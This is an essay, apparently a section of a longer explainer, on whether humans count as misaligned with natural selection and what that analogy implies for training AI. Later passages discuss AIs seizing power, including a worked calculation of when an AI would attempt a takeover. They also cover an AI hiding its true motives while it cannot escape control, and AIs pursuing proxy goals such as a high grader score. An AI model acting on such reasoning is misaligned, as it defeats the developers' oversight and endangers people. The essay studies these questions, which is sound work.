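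Cannell counts anything well above extinction as success, while his critics ask how close people come to having as many descendants as they could. One critic guesses that even a future that went well for humans would reach about 1% of the maximum by evolution's standard, and calls that a failure. Cannell replies that nobody would call a person with $100 billion a failure at being wealthy just because the most anyone could own is perhaps $100 trillion. Both standards are reasonable, but a man with two children who could have had fifteen through a sperm bank has done well by Cannell's and badly by his critics'.

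Cannell also doesn't mind that many individuals have no children. Most members of most species leave no descendants, and selection works by discarding them. He sees human psychology as several layers of protection, each of which fails in many people without endangering the species. If the other layers fail too often, he expects genes for deliberately pursuing descendants to spread. He also rejects the claim that people don't want fitness. The concept dates only from 1964, so an ancient Sumerian could not have thought of it, but a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin wanted fitness in every sense that Cannell thinks worth discussing.

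### Why a gene can spread while a species shrinks

The main objection is that selection increases a gene's relative frequency (its share among the competing versions in a population), not the number of organisms. The two are easy to confuse because a gene that helps its carriers have more offspring usually raises both, but one can rise without the other.

TekhneMakre, who later debated Cannell in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, proposed two imaginary genes to separate what spreads a gene from what benefits the species. The first gene slightly helps its carrier, but every copy slightly harms the whole species. The second slightly harms its carrier but helps everyone. Selection spreads the first and removes the second, even if the species dies out as a result.

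For example, imagine organisms that reproduce by copying themselves, so the population holds steady if each leaves one offspring on average. A share p of them carry a gene that makes them grab food in a way that spoils some of it for the whole population. Non-carriers leave 1.2 − 0.4p offspring each, and carriers leave 1.1 times as many.

At first, only 1% carry the gene, non-carriers leave about 1.20 offspring and carriers about 1.32, and the population grows by almost 20% per generation. Because carriers always leave 1.1 times as many offspring, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers also grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. Going from 1% to 99% means raising this ratio from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. This takes about 96 generations, since 1.1^96 is roughly 9,400.

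The population stops growing after about 55 generations, when about 65% carry the gene. By the time 99% carry it, carriers leave 0.88 offspring each and non-carriers 0.80. An organism that lost the gene through a mutation would still do worse than its neighbours, so selection keeps the gene common while the population shrinks by about 12% per generation. At that rate, a population of a million would fall to one organism in just over a hundred generations.

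Kaj Sotala, whose critique of the evolution argument was cited earlier on family size, gives a milder example from a biology textbook. Some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. The new trees spread because they capture the light and water that the bushes used to get. But growing a trunk takes a lot of resources, and once every plant has one, the trees mostly shade each other. Selection has then left the average plant less fertile, with each tree producing less fruit than the bushes did.

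One commenter on Cannell's essay thinks relative frequency can't be the right measure, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten while raising its own share to 100% would get a perfect score. Cannell's critics don't see such cases as an objection, because natural selection has no foresight and does nothing to prevent extinction. Their answer is correct about how selection works within a population.

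Cannell calls the choice of measure a nitpick because he thinks humans are a success by any reasonable measure. His stronger reply is that populations compete too. Suppose two islands each have 1,000 of the organisms from the example, and the harmful gene is carried by 990 on the first island and 10 on the second. After one generation, the carriers' share has risen slightly on both islands, to 99.1% and 1.1%. But the first population has fallen to about 884 while the second has grown to about 1,197, so the gene's share of the two islands together has dropped from 50% to 43%.

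A gene can therefore become more common within every group and still become less common overall. But this effect is hard to sustain. The second island eventually fills up, and its few carriers keep increasing their share, so in time it ends up like the first. Individuals are also born and die much faster than populations do, which gives selection among individuals many more chances to act. TekhneMakre concludes that nearly all selection is for genes that increase their share within a population, and this is what people mean when they argue from evolution to AI. Cannell thinks that selection at the larger scale is strong enough to matter, and points to the many defences organisms have against genes that spread at the body's expense.

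Even if he is right about that, most of the eight billion are not evidence for his view. The human population was a few million when farming began, and it grew because of farming, sanitation and medicine. If everyone has twice as many surviving children, every gene keeps the same share of the gene pool. The shares of all the versions of a gene always add up to 100%, so the species as a whole can't succeed or fail by this measure. Only individuals and their genes can. One commenter argues that people obviously don't maximize their genes' share of the next generation given their opportunities, and that they often know this and carry on anyway.

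### Is persistence the real target?

In 2023, Katja Grace, a researcher known for surveying AI experts about the future, made a broader case for human success. She was answering the common charge that if people cared about spreading their genes, this rich age would be full of families with fifty children. She argues that genes are only one of the things selection acts on, and that in the broadest sense it favours whatever tends to exist. Some things last, like rocks at the foot of a mountain, and some get copied, like tools and catchy ideas. Humanity may turn out to be exceptionally good at existing, because it might spread to other stars and galaxies.

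Grace thinks there is a large chance that people will destroy themselves, and she does not claim that they are trying as hard as they could to make humanity last. She is struck that urges that evolved for life 200,000 years ago could still lead to something as improbable as settling the universe.

Biologists and philosophers have a scholarly version of her idea, which arose partly from the Gaia hypothesis. That hypothesis holds that life and its physical surroundings form a system that generally behaves in ways that are good for life, such as keeping the temperature steady. Ordinary selection seems unable to explain such a system, because there is only one Earth and it has no offspring. Some theorists therefore propose that selection can also act through survival alone. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, call this "(almost) a tautological observation", because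 it amounts to noticing that things that survive have properties that let them survive. They still take persistence seriously as an explanation, and think it gains real explanatory power if the things that persist also change over time.

The idea is nearly a tautology, which is a problem for Grace's use of it. If the target is existence, everything that exists has hit it so far, and a creature could miss it only by disappearing. One critic of Cannell similarly objects that taking an extreme result of a search and declaring it the target all along makes misalignment impossible by definition. Cannell at least says that extinction would prove him wrong.

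Our species has also persisted for only about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have been around for hundreds of millions. Grace's optimism depends on a future that may not happen.

Her readers raised a further difficulty about AI. Surviving and gathering resources are useful for almost any goal, so we should expect capable creatures to do both, whatever they want. If humanity fills the galaxy, that will show it is good at surviving, but not that it kept any particular goal. For the same reason, knowing that an AI will last for a very long time would not reassure its developer about its goals.

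### Sotala's moths

Cannell and his critics disagree about what selection optimizes for, but they agree that it optimizes for something. Sotala doubts that it does. He thinks fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and that the trait itself is the target.

His example is a breeder who likes pale moths. Suppose a moth's colour depends on one gene with a light version and a dark version, and each moth has two copies. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies, which makes 120 light copies and 80 dark ones. The breeder lets every moth that looks pale reproduce. Other influences also affect colour, so the pale moths include all 36 with two light copies, 36 of the 48 with one of each and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies.

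If each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, and each of these carries one copy of the gene, the next generation receives 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. Dividing by the starting numbers gives a fitness of 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45 for the light version and 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5 for the dark one. The light version's share rises from 60% to 67.5%.

Sotala points out that it would be odd to say the breeder was optimizing for fitness. The breeder wanted pale moths, and the figures of 45 and 32.5 measure how much the choice favoured the light version. Whatever the breeder had chosen would have had the higher fitness, because that is how we calculate fitness. The arithmetic is the same if birds select the moths by eating the ones they can see.

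In nature the favoured trait also keeps changing. Light moths were common in England until soot blackened the cities and gave dark moths better camouflage. Light moths returned when the air became cleaner. In some bacteria, the favoured traits change in a cycle. A strain that makes a poison and its antidote kills off its rivals. Once every survivor is immune, making the poison wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote is then useless and disappears too, which leaves the population vulnerable to the next strain that makes the poison.

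If Sotala is right, we should judge people against the traits that selection actually favoured, such as a fondness for children, sexual jealousy or an appetite for food, rather than against an abstract standard of fitness. People still have these traits, so by that standard they have kept to their targets rather well.

Leogao agrees about the breeder but not about the birds. A breeder could pick a colour at random, and that choice would then determine the moths' fitness. In nature, the state of the trees comes first, and the colour that spreads is the one that helps moths survive and reproduce on them. Natural selection always favours traits through their effect on fitness, so it isn't a coincidence that dark moths did well in dark cities.

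This reply is largely right. Selection had favoured light moths for centuries, and someone who knew only that would have predicted more light moths after the soot came. Asking which moths would leave more offspring would have led them to predict the shift to dark moths. Fitness explains something that a list of past traits can't. Leogao's comparison is a program that learns the board game Go by playing other programs. A tactic may work early on and fail once the opponents learn to counter it, but training rewards winning throughout.

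Sotala answers that the reward for winning pushed the program towards winning board positions all along, whereas nothing pushed human brains towards a single goal of having descendants. People instead evolved many separate desires, some closely connected with reproduction and others hardly at all. But his critics can accept this, since it is their own explanation of why people don't want fitness. One rule can determine which traits spread without becoming anyone's goal. Sotala's argument does show that we shouldn't be surprised that people lack this goal, and that calling this a failure assumes they were supposed to have it.

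### Traits or molecules

Those who measure success by relative frequency still have to say what it is the frequency of. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 post, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares get this wrong. It claims that selection acts on Mendelian genes rather than molecular genes. A molecular gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a working molecule. A Mendelian gene is a unit of heredity that makes offspring resemble their parents in a certain respect.

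The post's best evidence is that organisms don't fill themselves with spare DNA. Copying the genome a few more times in every cell would take an animal very few resources. If fitness were the number of DNA molecules, selection would have favoured this long ago, and a tall person would be fitter than a short one just for having more cells. Human red blood cells even lose their DNA as they develop. The post acknowledges borderline cases, such as viruses and stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, but in general a molecule that never influences a new organism adds nothing to fitness.

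The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that people might care about "passing on some of our traits to the next generation" but not about genes specifically. The post calls this a confusion, because passing on traits is what it means to spread one's genes. Since most people want a future with many people like themselves in it, the post concludes that humans are somewhat aligned with natural selection.

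The first half of this argument is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. Selection favours one inherited variant over another, while someone who hopes there will be people in the future has no preference among variants. Parents are also selective about what they want to pass on. A mother may be delighted that her son has her sense of humour and relieved that he doesn't have her asthma, though a gene that raises the risk of asthma is as much a Mendelian gene as any other. She may care most that he speaks her language and shares her religion, neither of which he gets from her genes.

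The post adds that people with a stronger drive to reproduce might have ended up less numerous. Our other interests led to industrial civilisation, which caused the population to explode, so perhaps having them was no mistake. A commenter objects that nobody could measure such a thing, while we can easily see that people have far fewer babies than they could. Another difficulty is that industry feeds everybody, including people whose ancestors invented nothing. A gene that made its carriers have fewer children and spend the time on inventions useful to all would therefore resemble TekhneMakre's second gene, and selection would remove it. Such a gene could survive if inventors and their relatives kept enough of the benefit, but then that benefit would explain its survival, and the eight billion would be a side effect.

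### Descendants without DNA

The choice between traits and molecules would matter a great deal if people accepted the book's hypothetical treatment, which replaces DNA with other machinery. The supplement predicts they would, because people have accepted every such bargain so far, including tasty food and sex without pregnancy.

As with the digital daughter, we cannot settle this by looking at the past. One of Cannell's commenters points out that infinitely many standards fit the history of evolution equally well, including one that also counts DNA in accurate computer simulations, and that they differ only on cases that have not arisen yet. The maze in which every door is red raises the same problem, but its designer could say that doors were the goal, while evolution had no designer to say which standard is right.

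Cannell considers it obvious that the information in human DNA is what counts, not the material, so he would regard digital descendants who preserved and multiplied that information as a continuation of evolution's success. Another commenter warns that if we interpret "DNA" loosely enough, almost any future will count as a success.

The trait view gives a more definite answer, but that answer depends on whether the new machinery would record each person's inherited differences, which the book's supplement leaves open. If the machinery did record them, a child with her father's nose could pass it on, and the family's traits would continue without any DNA. If everybody received the same standard machinery, these differences would vanish, and the treatment would fail by the standard of traits as well as of molecules.

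Cannell also objects to using such futures as evidence at all. Cannell argues that none of this has happened, and that it is circular to predict that humans will abandon their genes and then cite the prediction as proof that humans are misaligned. A commenter replies that plans are evidence even before anyone carries them out. If researchers looked inside an AI and found it plotting to kill them, they would have evidence before it acted, and some people already say that they would leave their biological bodies at the first opportunity. Cannell agrees that observed intentions count. What these people say is therefore evidence about what some people want, but not about how many will get the chance or what will happen to human DNA.

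### The verdict for each target

The answers to the question of whether humanity is a success differ mainly because people have different targets in mind.

| If the target is | Humanity today | Descendants without DNA |
|---|---|---|
| A large number of people | A great success, as Cannell says | A success if they are numerous and count as people |
| A larger share for one's own inherited traits | Most people fall far short of what they could achieve | A success only if they inherit their parents' differences and multiply |
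| A larger share for one's own genes, in DNA | The same shortfall | A complete failure |
| The particular drives that selection favoured | Mostly a success, as Sotala says | A success if they keep those drives |
| Lasting as long as possible | Doing well, but with a short record | A success if they last |

The criterion in the argument from evolution to AI is relative inclusive fitness, which corresponds to the second and third rows. On the third of the four questions, how well a desire serves fitness now, people's wishes about family size fall far short in both rows. Cannell's figures don't change this, but they are evidence against a stronger claim that some readers take from the argument, that a mind with the wrong goals must soon ruin whatever it was selected for. Humans have always had the wrong goals, and their genes still exist in enormous numbers.

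In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares accepts that it makes no sense to ask whether evolution "wanted" many descendants or many copies of our genome, but he does not find this comforting. If evolution could shout at us to keep our DNA, he writes, we wouldn't particularly care, and he expects an AI to be just as indifferent when people's wishes turn out to be vague or contradictory. Unlike natural selection, people can explain what they meant, but the explanation would help only if the AI already wanted to do what they meant, just as a biology lesson does not make anyone want more descendants.

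## Near misses and wide misses compared

The four questions are more useful for judging how far a particular desire has strayed from fitness than population figures, which reveal little about it. The table gives the answers for each human case.

| Desire | What people want | Service to fitness in ancestral conditions | Service to fitness now | Do people who know want to close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
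| Sweetness | A taste, and probably flavours the gut has linked with sugar | Close: sweet food supplied scarce energy | Mixed: too much sugar harms health, and sweeteners supply no energy, but the loss of fitness is probably small | No, they cut down for their health or looks |
| Sex | Pleasure, closeness, a particular partner | Close but imperfect | Poor wherever people use contraception | No, they use contraception because it prevents pregnancy |
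| A family of a certain size | A number of children that suits their money, work and friends | Uncertain | Poor in rich countries | No, those with regrets miss a child and not the genes |
| Children | A child to love and bring up, preferably the couple's own | Close: the babies people cared for were mostly kin | Raises fitness, but to far below what is possible | Hardly anyone |
| Art and music | Beauty, sound, feeling, company | Unknown | Probably a small cost | No |

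The desires have a similar history, in that sweetness was associated with energy, sex with conception, and a baby in one's arms with shared genes. Music may be a partial exception, since it may be a by-product that selection never favoured.

Near misses and wide misses differ in how close the thing people want is to fitness. Children are the closest, because most people prefer a child who carries their genes, and art is the furthest. Sex and sugar lie in between. People have descendants through sex, and sugar feeds the body that bears them, but people can want either without thinking of children.

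This order changes when we ask how well each desire serves fitness now. A couple who adopt a stranger's baby satisfy the desire closest to fitness, but adopting passes on none of their genes. Spending evenings at concerts satisfies the desire furthest from fitness and may not reduce a couple's fitness at all. A father of two who never thinks of donating sperm has far fewer offspring than he could, although he may love children more than anything else.

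When a desire is close in content to fitness, satisfying it in the usual way also promotes fitness. Once people can satisfy it another way, they may get everything they wanted and almost no fitness. Only the last column has nearly the same entry in every row.

### Soares's separate claims

Soares found that people who disputed his use of the human case were often arguing about different things, so he separated his claims. One is that humans do not literally maximize inclusive fitness and regularly trade some of it for other things they value. He hopes nobody will dispute this. Another is that an AI that valued goodness the way we value fitness would produce a poor future. He thinks this is clear too, but accepts that it is more open to argument.

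Soares supports the claim about humans with a hypothetical offer in which someone would kill you now and use your atoms to build an entity that does everything those atoms can do to spread your particular genes. A creature that wanted only fitness would consider this almost the best offer it could receive. Soares asks readers whether they feel that way or find it abhorrent.

Fear of death can't be the whole reason for refusing, since many parents would die to save one child. Soares says he would eagerly accept the offer if the entity pursued what he himself would want on fuller reflection. But he adds that he would expect it to bring him back before long, which makes that offer much easier to accept.

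Refusing the offer supports the claim that people do not maximize fitness, but it doesn't show how far they are from wanting to. A woman who cared about little except her descendants, but wanted to be there to watch them grow up, might refuse as firmly as someone who never wanted children.

The claim about AI needs a further argument. An AI that valued goodness as we value fitness would want things that went along with good behaviour in training, perhaps grateful replies or high ratings, and would still want them once it could get them without behaving well. Soares imagines it inventing condoms for goodness, which would let it use the stars for its own satisfaction without any risk of producing real fun. Parents seem to offer a more hopeful comparison. If an AI cared about friendship and art as much as parents care about their children, any strange interests it also had might not matter.

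Some of Soares's critics would accept a kind AI with odd interests, much as parents accept a grown child whose hobbies they don't share. *Niceness is unnatural* describes their argument that training among other agents, or training designed with friendliness in mind, may naturally produce a compassionate AI. Soares lists two pressures behind this argument. An AI's mind has to be small enough to run, so it must work through subgoals that may resemble ours, and the AI lives among others who treat it according to whether they can trust it. On this view, similar pressures made people fair and honest.

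Soares calls this wishful thinking about where human kindness came from. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* is more hopeful about AIs that do have such motives, arguing that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too. But it describes giving an AI good social motives as an unsolved problem.

### How a small difference can grow

Soares is pessimistic mainly because the best option by any standard is often an extreme one, and standards that rank ordinary options similarly can rank extreme ones completely differently. He expects any mismatch between an AI's goals and ours to grow when the AI leaves the conditions of its training and begins to optimize hard.

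This could happen in a simple model where an agent always picks the option that scores highest on a proxy. For 999 out of 1,000 options, the proxy score equals the true value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The remaining option has a true value of 0 but a proxy score of 20. The proxy is a very near miss if judged by how often it is right.

Giving an agent more options to choose among, without changing its goal, first improves the result and then ruins it. With only 30 options, the agent will probably meet no impostor, and it gets an average true value of about 9.4, compared with 5 if it chose at random. With 1,000 options, it meets at least one impostor 63% of the time, and the average drops to 3.7. With 10,000 options, it almost always picks an impostor and gets almost nothing.

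Sex with reliable contraception resembles the model's impostors, because it satisfies the desire about as well as any other sex but produces no descendants. But the model collapses only because its impostors score higher than every genuine option. If they scored 8 instead of 20, an agent with 10,000 options would nearly always choose a genuine one. Sucralose is closer to that case, at least for mice, whose guts lead them back to sugar. How much a small difference grows depends on whether good substitutes exist, which we can't infer from the size of the difference.

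Jacob Cannell, who counts the human population as evolution's success, compares the direction in which people want the world to move with the direction in which an AI moves it. In his model, the benefit to people is the distance the AI moves the world multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. People get 98% of the possible benefit if the angle is 10 degrees and half if it is 60 degrees. Doubling the AI's power doubles the benefit at any angle below 90 degrees, so a near miss becomes more valuable as the AI becomes stronger.

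A commenter objected that the angle changes. New abilities create new kinds of options, such as moving human minds onto computers, and among these the two directions may be unrelated. Cannell replied that every agent fails in some imaginable situation. He compared himself to someone who infers a rule from the numbers 0, 1, 3, 7, and his opponent to someone who rejects the rule because they predict that 31 will come next.

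But developers deciding whether to give an AI more power have to guess the next result. In the model with impostors, Cannell's picture holds for up to about 30 options and fails after that, and developers could not foresee the failure from the results for the first 30.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that anyone has yet shown when small differences grow in this way. He points out that the usual arguments would also apply between people. The values of two friends differ slightly, as do one person's values at 20 and at 60. If any small difference led to disaster under strong optimization, we should also fear an all-powerful friend. He does not treat this as a refutation, because perhaps we should fear such a friend, and because AIs differ from people much more than people differ from each other.

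Yudkowsky no longer thinks near misses of this kind are likely. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that current technology is too crude to give us an AI that cares about love, happiness and honour but not music and freedom. He expects AIs to learn goals that look roughly right in training but that, when maximised outside it, produce results very different from what developers hoped for. Judged by its results, such a goal would be a near miss in training and a wide miss afterwards, as sexual desire has been for fitness.

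### The weak and strong versions

Kaj Sotala distinguishes two versions of the argument from evolution. The weak version is that an AI's behaviour may depart from its training objective by some unknown amount in new conditions, and that developers need to learn how to deal with this. The strong version is that human behaviour is now completely disconnected from fitness, so we have good reason to expect an AI to stray until its original goal is practically unrecognizable. Sotala accepts the weak version. He says that he and probably other readers took the strong one from what they read, though he doesn't insist that anyone meant to defend it.

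The human cases support the weak version but provide little evidence for the strong one. Human desires vary too much in how well they still serve fitness for anyone to call human behaviour completely divorced from it.

Leogao, who debated Sotala about art and birth rates, thinks the weak version was always the whole argument and is sufficient. It is sufficient if even a moderate departure by a very capable system would do great harm. That depends on what the system can do, and we can't establish it from how far human desires have strayed from fitness.

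Sotala also judges distance by whether people separated by thousands of years would understand each other. Modern readers can follow the motives of characters in Gilgamesh and Homer, and an anthropologist can live with a remote tribe and learn roughly how its members think. His hardest case is a tribal warrior who admires courage in battle and would find office life disgusting. Sotala suggests that the warrior wants love, respect and power, as office workers do, and learned that fighting was the way to get them. If he saw that our society offers other ways to get them, he might find it less horrible.

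A commenter on Sotala's critique makes a similar point about prediction. An anthropologist watching people 100,000 years ago would have noticed empathy, parental love and a desire for revenge, and if she had predicted that these would last, she would have been right. She would not have said that people were trying to have as many babies as possible.

Both arguments are good evidence that human desires have lasted, but they differ in what they compare AI developers to. Soares compares developers to natural selection, whose criterion, inclusive fitness, people never adopted. Sotala in effect compares them to our ancestors, who might approve of much that we do because we inherited their desires. Sotala's comparison is better if training gives an AI desires that its developers share. If training gives it only proxies for what they wanted, the human case suggests that the proxies may last just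 as well.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller believes evolution has aligned brains with genes quite well. Genes change slowly and perceive nothing, yet they build much quicker brains that generally lead animals to survive and reproduce. Miller thinks this works because animals have many specific fears, appetites and preferences rather than one general goal.

Mate choice shows the advantage of specific inborn preferences. An animal that had to learn from results which mates were suitable would wait months or years to see how its offspring turned out, and many invertebrates die before they see theirs. An inborn preference for healthy adults outside the family works from the start. Miller adds that rivals could easily manipulate an animal with a single general goal, and that the animal could easily cheat itself by finding a way to feel successful without reproducing.

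His evidence is mostly about how well desires serve fitness in the conditions where they evolved, and by that measure many animals are near misses. He still isn't optimistic about AI, because today's animals descend from those whose desires happened to work, and he estimates that quadrillions of others failed. AI developers can't risk failing that often. A commenter pointed out in reply that evolution solves every problem by enormous amounts of trial and error, even those an engineer would find easy. So neither the number of failures nor the eventual successes show how hard it is to align AI.

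### When a near miss is good enough

Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong goals would probably lead to an almost worthless future if an AI pursued them over the long term with unlimited power. But he doesn't think developers should try to build an AI they could trust to run the universe without correction. He wants AIs that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, and he argues that such AIs can be safe even if their motives are somewhat strange.

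In one example, an AI avoids deceiving people because it values honesty. Another values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI that values schmonesty is still safe if the two concepts also match in the dangerous situations it actually meets. People's ideas of honesty differ slightly too, and we often trust someone who would disagree with us about a far-fetched case.

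Carlsmith compares this use of a concept to sorting photographs of cats. A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still sort nearly all of them correctly, but the oddity would matter much more if the program had to produce the most catlike image possible. In the impostor model, likewise, an agent that takes the first option scoring above 9, rather than the highest-scoring one, gets a genuine option 99% of the time, however many options there are.

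Many human desires are limited. Most people who want children want two or three, and nobody wants an infinite amount of sugar. Some unintended AI goals could be similarly limited. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to award it a high score, which its developers could easily arrange. It proposes that developers consider satisfying such wishes as long as they haven't caught the AI behaving dangerously.

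*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that an AI with many preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always have a use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith answers that an AI can want more and still not try to take over, because it may dislike the necessary steps or want to avoid the consequences of failing. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that trying to take over would have almost no downside for the AI.

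A rough calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose an AI would gain 10 units by seizing power and lose 20 if it tried and failed, and that it dislikes the act enough to subtract 3 units either way. With an even chance of success, trying is worth 5 − 10 − 3 = −8 units on average, so it does not try. With a 99% chance, trying is worth 9.9 − 0.2 − 3 = 6.7 units, so it does. The same motives become dangerous once the chance of success rises above about 77%.

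If the dislike counted for 12 instead of 3, the AI would not try even when it was certain to succeed. Carlsmith warns that very heavy prohibitions could make an AI too cautious to be useful, and that it might find a route to power they don't cover. Sotala's account of family size includes a harmless human parallel. Farming cultures developed taboos against infanticide, and modern contraception later let people have small families without breaking those taboos.

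A reader of Carlsmith's essay raised the more serious difficulty that an AI caring only about its reward would also behave well for as long as it could not escape control. We can therefore learn little from its good behaviour under restrictions about what it would do without them. This problem does not arise with a program that sorts photographs, which has no incentive to hide its mistakes. Carlsmith shares the worry about deception but treats it as a separate problem from strange motives.

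In the human cases, the harm to fitness depends on how much power people have to get what they want and on what limits their pursuit of it. Foragers probably felt much the same sexual desire as people in Seoul do, but they had no reliable way to avoid pregnancy over decades of having sex. People now have almost unlimited access to sugar, but the desire to stay healthy and attractive keeps many of them from eating all they could.

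Limits protect a target only if they happen to favour it or if whoever imposes them cares about it. People constantly restrain one another, but rarely for the sake of fitness, so a balance of power among humans has done little to protect it. Several AIs that shared the same misgeneralized goal might likewise keep each other in check without protecting anything people value. Human developers do care about the target and can impose limits for its sake while they can still enforce them. Carlsmith therefore places most of his hope in AIs of intermediate ability, whose options developers can still restrict, and wants those AIs to help find a way to avoid building superintelligent AIs with alien motives.

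## How natural selection and gradient descent shape a mind

The argument from evolution depends mostly on the premise that gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that matter. Both improve a score through many small, unplanned changes. But natural selection changes genes, which build a brain that then learns on its own, while gradient descent directly changes the network that does the thinking. Because of this difference, some critics believe we can learn almost nothing about AI from the human case.

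### Two update rules

In 1970 George Price, an American working in London, published an equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If offspring inherit the trait exactly, it reduces to

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄

Here z is the trait, w is an individual's number of offspring, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The full equation has a second term for differences between parents and their offspring.

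Suppose three parents, each reproducing alone, carry their infants for 1, 2 and 3 hours a day and raise 1, 2 and 3 offspring respectively. The average is 2 for both hours and offspring. To find the covariance, we multiply each parent's hours by its number of offspring (giving 1, 4 and 9), average the results to get 14/3, and subtract the product of the two averages, 4, which leaves 2/3. Dividing by w̄, the average number of offspring, gives 1/3, so the average carrying time rises from 2 hours to 2⅓.

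Gradient descent changes each parameter of a network by the rule

new value = old value − η × slope of the error

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that developers choose. Suppose a parameter is 2 and the slope is −4, which means that the error falls as the parameter rises. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new value is 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. The program does this for every parameter at once.

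In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, the evolutionary biologist Frank (2025) shows that the rules for natural selection and gradient descent have the same form. In natural selection, the covariance between a trait and fitness equals the slope of fitness against the trait multiplied by the trait's variance, which measures how much individuals differ. Gradient descent also multiplies a slope by another number, the learning rate. Frank presents this shared form as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so it doesn't predict what a creature or a network will want.

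However, natural selection works only when individuals differ. If all three parents carried their infants for two hours, the covariance would be zero and selection would change nothing, however useful a third hour might be. Gradient descent can calculate the slope for a single network, without needing different networks to compare it with.

### Mutation as approximate gradient descent

Natural selection depends on random mutations, while gradient descent calculates which changes will help. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that this difference nearly disappears when mutations are small. Their procedure adds a small random number to every parameter of a network, measures the error again, and then keeps or rejects the change. A strict version rejects every change that raises the error. A looser version sometimes keeps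 such a change, with a probability that falls as the increase in error grows.

In the looser version, the parameters on average follow gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation and β measures how strictly the procedure rejects harmful changes. A single run fluctuates around this average path. The strict version also moves downhill on average, but its average speed doesn't depend on the steepness of the slope.

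Whitelam and colleagues tested the strict version on two networks, one with 90 parameters and one with 7,489, that had to reproduce a sine wave. They averaged 1,000 runs for the small network and 100 for the large one. The averages closely matched the networks that gradient descent produced.

However, mutation is much less efficient. By their formula for the strict version, an attempted mutation moves the network downhill by about 0.4σ on average. But a mutation of all 7,489 parameters covers about 87σ, more than 200 times as far, and nearly all of that is sideways. The gap widens as networks grow, which helps explain why developers calculate slopes.

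This result removes one reason for dismissing the human case, since blind variation can produce the same outcome as calculation. But it covers only a simple kind of evolution, with one network at a time and no sexual reproduction or competition within a population. The procedure also mutates the network's parameters, whereas a genetic mutation changes the instructions for growing a brain.

### One life and one training example

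A person makes many thousands of decisions, but those decisions affect natural selection only through how many descendants the person and their relatives leave. Luck also affects that number, so whether a particular gene helps is clear only from an average over many carriers.

A language model gets far more detailed corrections. In the first stage of its training, it predicts the next word of a text, and gradient descent uses the difference between the prediction and the actual word to calculate a separate slope for every parameter. We can measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A family size between zero and eight provides at most 3.2 bits, and a word from a list of 50,000 provides at most 15.6, so a page of 500 words could provide over 2,000 times as much information as one life. The real amount for a page is lower because many words are easy to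 guess.

*The Standard Analogy* is a fictional dialogue in which an optimist and a pessimist about AI debate how much the gap between human desires and inclusive fitness matters. The optimist attributes the odd mixture of human desires to sparse feedback. If selection favors only the spread of genes, many different sets of desires can satisfy it, and accidents of the ancestral environment determine which one appears. The optimist argues that developers can instead train a network on billions of examples of what it should produce, which leaves much less room for surprises.

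The pessimist answers that developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its own actions. The optimist thinks this is fairly safe as long as most of the system's abilities come from imitating human text and the later rewards only adjust them. Developers often also penalise outputs that the original model would hardly ever have produced. The optimist's argument weakens as rewards account for more of what a system can do. A reward at the end of a long task is also sparse, because a single number scores everything the system did.

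Detailed feedback also has to come from examples that are varied enough to narrow the range of possible goals. Those in the imaginary maze were not, because every door was red.

### The genome and the network

Quintin Pope, who studies how people and AI systems come to value things, thinks writers on AI have compared evolution with the wrong part of AI development. In *My objections to We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he distinguishes three levels of a learning system.

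| What it does | In a person | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores the results of learning | Connections between neurons | Parameters |
| Applies them to the current situation | Activity of neurons | Activity in the network |

Natural selection changes the genome, while gradient descent changes a model's parameters. The human counterpart of those parameters is the connections in the brain, which change through learning within a lifetime. Selection has little direct influence on them. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, while a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Even if the whole genome only described the brain, each bit would have to specify more than 10,000 connections.

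In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope (2022) had already drawn conclusions about goals from this difference. Selection shaped how people learn and their reward circuitry, the parts of the brain that respond to things like food and strengthen whatever behaviour led to them. These and a person's experiences determine what the person values. Pope argues that once we know how a person learns, their reward circuitry and their experiences, we learn nothing more about their values from knowing that selection favoured fitness.

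Pope also argues that selection could not have made people want fitness. Nobody in the ancestral environment had the concept of inclusive fitness, so people could not differ in how much they cared about it. By Price's equation, a trait that doesn't vary has no covariance with fitness, and selection can't increase it. Pope compares this to trying to make a plane land at a particular airport when one can choose only the shape of its fuselage at take-off and doesn't know where the airport is. An AI system, by contrast, will probably learn what people value while gradient descent is still changing the system.

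The 2026 post that defended the trait view of fitness goes further, arguing that no genome could specify a brain that would reliably come to want a highly abstract goal, whatever environment it grew up in. Brains that want such a goal may be possible, but if no genome of reasonable size can produce them, selection's failure to do so is very weak evidence about a process that shapes brains directly. By this reasoning, the human case would be a good warning to developers who hoped to give an AI its goals just by choosing its architecture and learning rate, but nobody is trying to do that.

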